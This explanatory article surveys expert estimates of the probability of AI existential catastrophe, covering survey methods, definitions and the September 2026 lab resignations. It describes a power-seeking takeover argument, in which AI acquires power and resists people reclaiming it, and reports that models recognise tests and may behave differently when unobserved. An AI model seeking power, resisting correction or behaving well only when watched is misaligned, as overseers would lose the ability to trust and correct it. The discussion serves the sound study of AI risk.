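# Expert disagreement on the probability of AI existential catastrophe and the role of technical expertise

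## What the estimates measure

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause human extinction, or will leave people alive but permanently without power over their future. Estimates of its probability range from close to zero to above 99%. Well-known AI researchers have given estimates at both ends of this range, which has led to a second dispute over whether skill in building AI systems qualifies a person to judge what those systems will do to society and, if not, whose estimate a layperson should believe.

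Estimates of the probability of AI existential catastrophe are hard to compare because people may have different outcomes and time periods in mind and make different assumptions about what happens first. Two people can give estimates of 5% and 90% while expecting much the same future, or both give 10% while expecting quite different ones.

### Extinction and disempowerment

The term existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) lists extinction as one of four classes of existential risk. In the other three, civilisation permanently stalls before reaching technological maturity, reaches maturity in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches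 it in good condition and then ruins its own prospects.

The broad definition includes cases that a count of survivors would miss. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. The definition's boundaries are also unclear. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction can count. Greaves argues that humanity's replacement by successors with human intelligence and a human capacity for well-being might be no loss from an impartial standpoint, even if they were artificial. And nobody living just after a takeover could be certain that it was permanent. Two people who foresee the same event may therefore disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

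In the dispute over AI, "doom" usually means either extinction or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but no longer decide what happens to them. Confusing the two can create false disagreements and hide real ones. A commenter on King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) illustrated this with an invented conversation. Alice says her probability of doom is 90%, meaning disempowerment. Bob says his is 5%, meaning extinction, and adds that AI is worth the risk. He doesn't mention that he thinks disempowerment is 95% likely and accepts it for the sake of progress. Alice concludes that they disagree about the facts, when they actually disagree about whether disempowerment is acceptable.

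### The argument and its nickname

The best-known route to such an outcome is loss of control. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, broke the argument into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), each with a deadline of 2070. First, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would let them do. Second, people have strong incentives to build and deploy these systems. Third, systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. Fourth, some deployed systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, the problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses its power.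 Sixth, that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. The central claim is that power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable planner with the wrong objective has a reason to acquire it and to resist people who try to take it back.

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) discusses both loss of control and the deliberate use of powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen. Some estimates include deaths from deliberate use and others leave them out.

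The shorthand for these estimates is p(doom), where p stands for probability. The programmer Tim Tyler appears to have coined it in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. The term stayed among insiders until 2023, when OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and senior figures in the field began to warn of the danger in public. It reached a far larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, posted an accusation that the leading labs were gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

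A p(doom) is a degree of belief. It cannot be calculated from past outcomes, because there are no known cases of a civilisation building superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Bostrom takes the relevant probability to be the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have given the evidence now available. In his example, a cave that may house a hungry lion is unsafe to enter for anyone who cannot tell whether the lion is there. Axios notes that inside a lab, "10%" can express enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as they would hear a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash.

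### Time spans

King lists several meanings of p(doom), including the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years and the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, take the usual meaning to be the chance of human extinction within the 21st century. Many people give a p(doom) without specifying a period.

If the risk of catastrophe in each decade is *r*, the chance of avoiding one for ten decades is (1 − *r*)¹⁰, so the risk over a century is 1 − (1 − *r*)¹⁰. A constant risk of 10% per decade gives 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65% over a century. This is less than the 100% obtained by adding the risks for each decade, because later decades carry risk only if no catastrophe has already happened. By the same formula, a 10% risk over a century is equivalent to roughly 1% per decade.

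Converting estimates to the same time period can change the size of a disagreement. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend), put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that AI researchers' median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years was 5%. At a constant rate, 5% per century is about 0.5% per decade, so the gap is closer to a factor of twenty than a factor of two. It is wider still because Hubinger's estimate covers only extinction.

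Assuming a constant rate is convenient, but it may be a poor assumption for AI. If the danger peaks when the first superhuman systems arrive and then passes, a person could consistently put 12% on the coming decade and 13% on the century. The century figure must be at least as high as the decade figure, but how much higher depends on how much risk the person expects after the decade ends.

### Conditions

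Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence for good if developers build it before they have better ways of aligning it, as he wrote in a statement that Axios quotes. The statement leaves open how likely anyone is to build superintelligence in that way, and Christiano added only that most people "could" die if control were lost. It is a conditional estimate, and to set it beside an unconditional one a reader has to supply the missing probabilities:

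P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if built) × P(built) + P(catastrophe if not built) × P(not built)

Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving this century, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it arrives and 2% if it does not. Their overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 0.6, or about 21%. A headline could accurately report either 50% or 21% as their view. Two people can also give the same overall estimate while disagreeing about the risks and wanting different policies. Ignoring the small chance of catastrophe without superintelligence, someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely (20%) but very dangerous (50%) arrives at 10%, and so does someone who thinks it is likely (80%) but fairly manageable (12.5%).

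Carlsmith's estimate applies the same rule to a longer chain. He gave each of the six steps a probability, assuming the earlier ones had come true, and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. Modest differences on every step can produce very different totals. Six steps at 60% each come to just under 5%, at 70% to about 12%, and at 90% to 53%. Carlsmith's total covers only one route to catastrophe, so someone who accepted it and also feared engineered pandemics would have to give a higher estimate.

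The most troublesome condition is how people respond to the risk. An estimate may assume that governments and companies carry on as they are, or it may already include the speaker's guess about how hard they will try to prevent disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the field's most pessimistic voices, objects to people exchanging p(doom) figures partly for this reason. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a thread in which he asks for probabilities that depend on a stated course of action, and would rather hear what minimum policy a person thinks would prevent extinction.

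### Wording

Differences in wording affect the estimates in ways that logic cannot justify. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely human inability to control future AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median answer was 10%. The second estimate should not be higher, because inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome. No respondent saw both versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome feel more likely.

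The choice of respondents matters too. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers asked an audience at Harvard University an adapted form of the first question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band. The researchers list several likely reasons why this was so much higher than 5%: the audience had chosen to attend and was a different population from AI researchers; the question added a phrase about "unimpeded" development and offered bands instead of letting people give any number; and more than two years had passed, during which AI had advanced a good deal.

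Signatures on public statements are another kind of evidence. Hundreds of AI scientists and public figures have signed a 2023 declaration by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) records that the declaration ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The declaration gives no probability, so someone who thinks the risk is 1% and someone who thinks it is 90% can both sign it.

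### Medians, means and odds

Surveys report a group's answers as a median, which is the middle answer when they are ranked, or a mean, which is their sum divided by the number of people. If five people say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 21.6%, with 18 of those points coming from one person. The answers in Grace and colleagues' survey are lopsided in the same way, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on their broadest extinction question. A writer could therefore make AI researchers sound calm or alarmed by choosing which figure to quote, and either figure would be accurate.

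Odds express a probability as the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not, so 10% is 1 to 9. They are useful near 0% and 100%, where percentages hide large differences. Moving from 0.01% to 1% multiplies the odds by about a hundred, as does moving from 50% to 99%. Both changes therefore require evidence of about the same strength, although the first is less than one percentage point and the second is 49.

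| Risk over a century | Odds | Constant risk per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 6.7% |
| 65% | 1.9 to 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 21% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 37% |

### Choosing between experts

Even when estimates cover the same outcome, period and condition, they differ widely, and some of the difference is between groups. AI researchers are people who publish or work on the technical side of AI, whether or not they study its risks. Lab staff work for the companies that build the most capable systems. AI safety researchers spend most of their time on preventing severe harm from AI. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-term questions about world events. Scholars of society and technology, such as historians, economists and sociologists, study how new technologies change the societies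 that adopt them. The groups overlap, and Hubinger, for example, belongs to the first three.

Grace and colleagues say their respondents have no known special skill at forecasting but are among the people best placed to make informed guesses. Much of the dispute is about whether both claims can be true.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes the general problem as that of a novice facing two experts who contradict each other on a subject where the novice has no opinion worth relying on. He identifies five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments each side gives, agreement from other experts, the judgement of third parties (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

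Experts' arguments are hard for an outsider to check directly because many of the premises take specialist knowledge to assess. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how a debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other does not, that suggests the first knows more, although a practised debater can give the same impression without knowing more.

The number of experts who hold a view is less informative than it seems. When a second expert agrees with a first, the second opinion adds evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Followers who would repeat their teacher's view either way add no evidence, however many there are. This applies to both camps in the AI dispute, since people who share an employer, a forum or a set of founding texts may share their conclusions for that reason. According to Goldman,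 credentials also rest on agreement, because established experts certify newcomers who have mastered what the field already accepts.

He cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs to show how interests can bias conclusions. Studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions in 38% of cases, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. In AI, people disagree about the direction of the bias. Lab staff have a financial reason to play down the danger, but when Hubinger warned of it weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, many people took his warning as an advertisement of the product's power. Safety researchers depend on funders who take the danger seriously.

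Goldman suspects that track record may be the novice's best guide to which experts to trust, because specialist claims can become checkable with time. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, for example, but anyone can see whether it happens on the predicted day. But nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction from AI, and each year without extinction is only weak evidence against a forecast that covers a century. Any usable track record has to come from other questions, and somebody must then judge how well success on those questions predicts accuracy about extinction.

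People who disagree about whose estimate should count rely on different kinds of evidence from this list. Those who defer to the people who build AI mainly cite their credentials, and critics usually reply that these show knowledge of machines rather than societies. Others favor specialists in AI risk on the grounds that they have examined the arguments most closely, or superforecasters because of their track record. Those who distrust every estimate doubt that any of the five kinds of evidence applies to an unprecedented event.

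## How far apart the published estimates lie

Prominent people in AI have put the probability of catastrophe anywhere from about 10% to 99.99%, and others with equally firm views give no number. Scribner collected the positions of Roman Yampolskiy, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Yann LeCun, and Axios collected those of Hubinger and Christiano. Geoffrey Hinton's latest figure comes from a *Guardian* interview, which 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reported in Chinese. Journalists often repeat a number without saying what outcome or period it covers.

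| Person | Estimate | Date | Outcome | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | By September 2026 | "Doom", not defined | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | By September 2026 | A catastrophic outcome | Not stated | Not stated |
| Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok chatbot | About 20% | By September 2026 | "Doom", not defined | Not stated | Not stated |
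| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer and Nobel laureate | 10–20% | October 2026 | Human extinction | Coming decades | Not stated |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | September 2026 | Human extinction | Next decade | Not stated |
| Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy | More than 10% | May 2022 | Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to AI | By 2070 | None |
| Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | No number, but expects it | By September 2026 | Permanent loss of control over superintelligence | Not stated | Developers build it before they have better ways of aligning it |
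| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | No number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | By September 2026 | "Doom", not defined | Not stated | Not stated |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No number; objects to the practice | Undated | Human extinction | Not stated | Wants estimates tied to a stated course of action |

The odds implied by 99.99% are about 90,000 times those implied by 10%. Different definitions of doom may account for some of that gap, but Yampolskiy's estimate implies almost no chance of a good outcome of any kind, while Amodei's implies at least a 75% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

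People who think the risk is very small seldom give it a number. LeCun called any estimate a wild guess. His comparison with nuclear war sets an upper limit, but an unknown one, because he gave no probability for nuclear war either. The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* put its title question to five experts, and three answered no. A "no" could mean zero, or one in a thousand, or only that other dangers matter more. Lists of p(doom) figures probably skew high because they omit people who reject the question and give no number.

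Similar estimates can also differ in the period and outcome they cover. Hubinger, Hinton and Carlsmith each gave an outcome and a period, and all three mentioned 10%. Carlsmith's figure covers the 48 years from 2022 to 2070, or about 2% per decade at a constant rate. Hinton's is 10% to 20% over a period that The Conversation gives as three decades, or 3.5% to 7% per decade at a constant rate. Hubinger's is above 10% for a single decade and covers only extinction.

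### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI, usually puts the existential risk at 10% to 20%. In a 2024 video, he said his own estimate was above 50%, but he did not usually say so because other people thought the risk was lower. He gave 10% to 20% as a plausible figure after allowing for the opinions of everybody he knew.

The adjustment is reasonable for someone who respects the colleagues who disagree with him, but it is large, taking the odds from 1 to 1 down to somewhere between 1 to 4 and 1 to 9. Averaging Hinton's public figure with those of his more sceptical colleagues would therefore count their scepticism twice, once in their own answers and once in his. The other people in the table may or may not have made a similar adjustment.

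Hinton has given the same range, 10% to 20%, for two different outcomes. In 2025, according to TechSpot, he gave it as the chance that AI systems would "take over", and said he happened to agree with Musk. The Conversation and the October 2026 interview give it as the chance of extinction. A takeover might leave people alive, so the same range can fit both outcomes only if Hinton thinks a takeover would almost always lead to extinction, or if he means the range only as a rough estimate.

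Hinton also now expects the danger sooner. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), he told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026 that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or less. His probability is about the same as in 2024, so the shorter timeline implies a higher risk per decade.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that Hinton's number was not based on science or research. In the October interview, Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything and only wanted people to understand that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton also joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

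According to Scribner, Hinton had already told CNN in August that anyone who gives such a probability is expressing a gut feeling. On *Newsnight* he also said that nobody knows how to make the estimate, but that 10% seemed not unreasonable and 1% would be silly. So his figure is better evidence that he puts the risk well above 1% than that he puts it below 20%.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

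A survey asks everyone a question in the same words and does not depend on whom a journalist chose to quote. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. A journal published the paper two years later. AI Impacts collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues for AI research (five conferences and one journal). It found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 1,607 bounced. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) responded. The invitations described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views about its dangers, and offered $50 for a survey that typically took 16 minutes.

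Almost everyone answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person had to divide 100% probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. Most respondents also received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

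| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Will human inability to control future advanced AI cause it? | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Will future AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Will the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence be extremely bad? | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

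Answers to the general question ranged from 0% to 100%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the mean was 16.2% and that the middle 90% of answers lay between 0% and 70%. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 23 percentage points. With 1,321 answers, the margin of error on the mean is about 1.2 points, assuming the respondents were a random sample of researchers. Surveying more researchers would make the estimate of the mean more precise without reducing their disagreement.

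Kauk then put the general question to 241 language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. About a fifth of the accompanying explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written, as modified by the companies that trained the models. Someone who asks several chatbots could easily conclude, wrongly, that experts agree on 10%.

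Many respondents were unsure whether AI's long-run effects would be very good or very bad. Although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Of the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

### How much the wording mattered

The median doubled when the question named loss of control, but the share of people giving 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51% (last column of the table). People prefer round numbers, and very few answers to the general question can have fallen between 5% and 10%, so a few higher answers near the middle were enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. If the wording had no effect, random assignment would still produce a four-point gap between groups of these sizes roughly one time in ten.

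Even so, answers to the narrower question should have been lower, and they were not. The answers about long-run effects are more clearly inconsistent. Respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, and the worst category could include terrible outcomes other than extinction. Both features should have raised the answers, yet the mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, compared with 16.2% on the general extinction question. The format is a likely reason, because dividing 100% among five outcomes makes people think about the four that are not disastrous, while a question about extinction alone brings only extinction to mind.

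Fewer people gave a probability of 10% or more to a catastrophe within 100 years than to one at any time, as they logically should. The difference was only six points, which suggests that most of those who expect a catastrophe expect it this century or early in the next, or that many people did not pay much attention to the 100-year limit.

Grace and colleagues take the effects of wording as evidence against the accuracy of their own results, and cite a far larger effect from other research. In that research, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on whether the question included examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most people and may be less easily swayed. The AI Impacts surveys did not test this, because none of their questions included such examples.

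### Who answered, and when

The 85% of contacted researchers who did not reply might have answered differently. If 47% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more, the share among everyone contacted could be as low as 7%, if none of the others would have done so, or as high as 92%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable, but narrowing the range requires evidence about who chose to reply.

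Grace and colleagues looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. These imbalances probably had little effect on the results. The median answer to the extinction questions was 5% among both academics and industry researchers, and 59% of the highly cited authors gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

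The harder problem is that worried people may have been more eager to reply than calm people with the same job, sex and citation count. The vague invitation and the payment should have limited this. Only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts for the subject did not dominate the survey. But a suspicious recipient could have guessed that the survey would ask about extinction, because the emails linked to earlier rounds, which had attracted publicity for their questions about it, and AI Impacts had funding from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

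Answers varied somewhat with background. The median answer to the extinction questions was 10% among respondents with an undergraduate degree from Asia and 5% among those with degrees from Europe and North America. Long experience seems to go with slightly less worry. Among people with at least 20 years in their current field, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

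The median estimate was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the extinction question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Thinking about the question may raise people's estimates, or people who are already worried may think about it more. The paper also reports a much larger difference, with 71% of those who had thought a lot about the social effects of such machines giving extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. This is hard to believe, because the same appendix puts the median for people who had thought more at 5%, and if 71% of a group answer above 10%, its median must also be above 10%.

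The survey is also old, having taken place seven months after the release of GPT-4 and before the advances of 2024 to 2026. Expectations elsewhere have changed a lot since then. Grace and colleagues report that the median date forecast on the website Metaculus for the first general AI system moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 by 2025.

Between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved up from 2060 to 2047, yet the mean probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%. The share of researchers who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% to 38%. The median probability stayed at 5%, the same as in 2016.

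Grace and colleagues report that other surveys of technical researchers have also produced mixed results. A 2019 survey of authors at two of the same conferences found a median probability of 2% for extremely bad outcomes. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. At the low end, superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave a median probability of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100.

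### Leaders in AI safety

People who work on preventing catastrophe give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The odds implied by 25% are about six times those implied by the AI researchers' median of 5%, even though the 25% covers only 74 years and the 5% has no time limit. The lowest of the 59 answers was 5%, the same as the AI researchers' median.

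Selection must account for part of this gap. People who consider the risk negligible rarely make a career of preventing it, and the organisers warned that their sample probably leaned towards the worried. Critics added that the guest list favoured one school of thought within the field. Developments in AI between October 2023 and February 2026 may also explain some of the gap. Separating these effects would require asking both groups the same question at the same time.

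Half of the leaders answered between 14% and 50%, nine put the risk at 70% or more, and the highest answer was 95%. Selection does not explain this much disagreement among people who attend the same meetings and have read many of the same arguments.

Differing definitions caused some of the spread. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, and added that disempowerment need not make the future bad. Another would not count humanity as disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans like those alive today remained. A third pointed out that most people already have limited control over their lives.

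Different expectations about the speed of AI progress explain little of the disagreement about risk. The median answer for when there would be a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the dates account statistically for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Most of the disagreement is about what happens once such systems exist, or about what counts as a catastrophe.

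### Worry and probability

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London object to asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe. They argue that doing so conceals how uncertain and varied scientists' opinions are and leaves no room for people to describe the risk in another way. They also object that the AI Impacts survey treated its respondents as if they had privileged access to the future, and note that the organisation behind it has a particular interest in existential risk.

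In June and July 2024, the researchers ran their own survey, inviting 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers to take part without payment. About 7.6% started it. After removing unfinished surveys and people who had not given consent, the researchers had 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited. Their sample was broader than the AI Impacts sample and included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

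The researchers sorted the 3,718 answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into 51 categories, placing some answers in up to three. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by other kinds of misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, or about 126 people. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the sorting, calls the result a corrective to media hype about extinction.

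The UCL survey fairly challenges the idea that AI researchers spend their days worrying about extinction, but it does not show that they think extinction is unlikely. It recorded only each person's greatest worry, not how likely they thought their second or third was. Someone who believes that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity this century and is almost certain to fill the next election with fake videos may name the fake videos. If everyone thought this way, nobody would name existential risk in the UCL survey, yet the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey would be 5%. People may also name a worry because it is close at hand or because they can do something about it.

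The AI Impacts survey found both patterns in a single group of researchers. It asked 1,345 of its respondents how much concern each of eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion with 79%. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh when Grace and colleagues ranked the list by extreme concern. In another question, 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. These priorities are much the same as those in the UCL survey, although critics accuse the AI Impacts survey of dwelling on extinction.

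A 5% chance of extinction is an expected loss of 400 million of the 8 billion people now living, so it would be strange to believe that number and still worry more about fake videos. Perhaps many respondents wrote 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" and had little confidence in the number. However, 70% of those asked in the AI Impacts survey wanted society to give more priority to AI safety research, which suggests that they took some of the risks seriously. Researchers could help settle the matter by asking the same people both questions and having them explain their answers.

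The UCL figure of 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the researchers divided the categories. They counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety problems (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Including these would bring the figure to at most 12%, which would be more than any single category on the list. But other categories can be merged too, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use, so people's use of AI would remain the bigger worry under most groupings.

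Researchers' worries about AI varied with their beliefs about what it will be able to do. In the UCL survey, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI was inevitable, although the survey did not define the term. About 5% of that group named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of the other researchers. The others were more likely to worry about hype (10%, compared with 2% of those who considered AGI inevitable).

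Scribner reports on a study by the FutureTech group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts considered yet another outcome. They estimated how likely different kinds of AI risk were to cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. Dangerous capabilities came highest, at 21.5%, followed by cyberattacks and weapons at 21%. False information, the greatest concern in the AI Impacts survey, came lowest on the published chart, at 12.8%. A danger can be very likely to occur and worth worrying about, but still be less likely than others to cause a catastrophe.

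Figures above 20% for a five-year period can be consistent with a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment at any time, because catastrophic harm need not be permanent or threaten everyone. An attack that shut down a country's hospitals might count as catastrophic. Adding the figures for the different risks would not give their combined probability, because a single event, such as a cyberattack by an AI system with dangerous capabilities, could fall under several of them.

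## The view that those who build AI can judge its danger

People usually trust engineers to judge whether the things they build are safe, and many trust AI researchers in the same way. But researchers with excellent technical records have reached opposite conclusions about existential risk. Some of the people who train the most capable systems say that what they see at work frightens them, while others say that anyone who understands how the systems work can see that the fear is misplaced.

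### What lab staff know

Lab staff use AI systems before the public does. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that on 8 September 2026 OpenAI told journalists about a model far more powerful than any it had released. Training had begun eleven days earlier. Axios (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, argues that it would be reckless not to take people with such access seriously, but admits that their warnings were too vague to check.

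Lab staff also know how little anyone understands about the systems they make. Developers choose a network's structure and training material, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until its answers improve. Developers do not write out the model's behaviour as they would for an ordinary program. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in September that researchers had no reliable way to align such systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

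AI developers rely on tests to predict when a model will misbehave, because they have no formula like the one a bridge engineer uses to calculate the load at which a beam will break. Models have begun to recognise these tests, and a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently when it doesn't. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, as saying that such recognition is now "just a daily fact" of the work.

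The people who have tried to control AI systems are the right people to ask how well the methods work. But if the methods work poorly, the risk of catastrophe could still be 1% or 50%. Estimating that risk also requires judging how capable future systems will be, what they will try to do and how people will respond.

### The September 2026 warnings

Coxon, 27, had spent about three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He spent the last four months of that time at Anthropic and the rest at OpenAI. On 8 September he announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing to build superintelligence first because they expected their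 rivals to be less careful.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. Coxon thought the labs' safety work was too weak for the competitive pressure on it, but he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop such systems. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

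Evan Hubinger replied the same night that Coxon was correct and that people at Anthropic sincerely thought AI might wipe out humanity. He put the probability at more than 10% within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Marks, who said he was speaking only for himself, added that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI safety for the US government since leaving OpenAI, wrote that recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

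Fortune (2026) counts this as at least the fifth notable resignation or group statement about safety from the leading labs since 2023. In this case, people still at the company publicly agreed with the person who had left.

The link Marks describes between seniority and worry may arise because people worry more as they learn more, or because of who joined Anthropic first. Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, so its earliest and now most senior employees may have joined because they were already worried. Among AI researchers in general, the AI Impacts survey found that those with at least 20 years in their field were slightly less worried than the rest.

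Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon offered no proof. Coxon published no emails, described no occasion when managers had ignored a warning, and named no project that a regulator could stop. Staff may have good reasons for keeping their employer's secrets, but this weakens the argument from access. If lab staff know something alarming about unreleased systems, the public has heard about their alarm but not the evidence for it.

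The Pentagon responded on Thursday 10 September, when Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" of fears about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He attributed Coxon's post to a general fear of data centres and change. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports his view that the free market, industry cooperation and engagement with government could reduce the harms. These are reasons for confidence in institutions, but they don't address Coxon's claims about the technology.

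### What 1,171 employees signed

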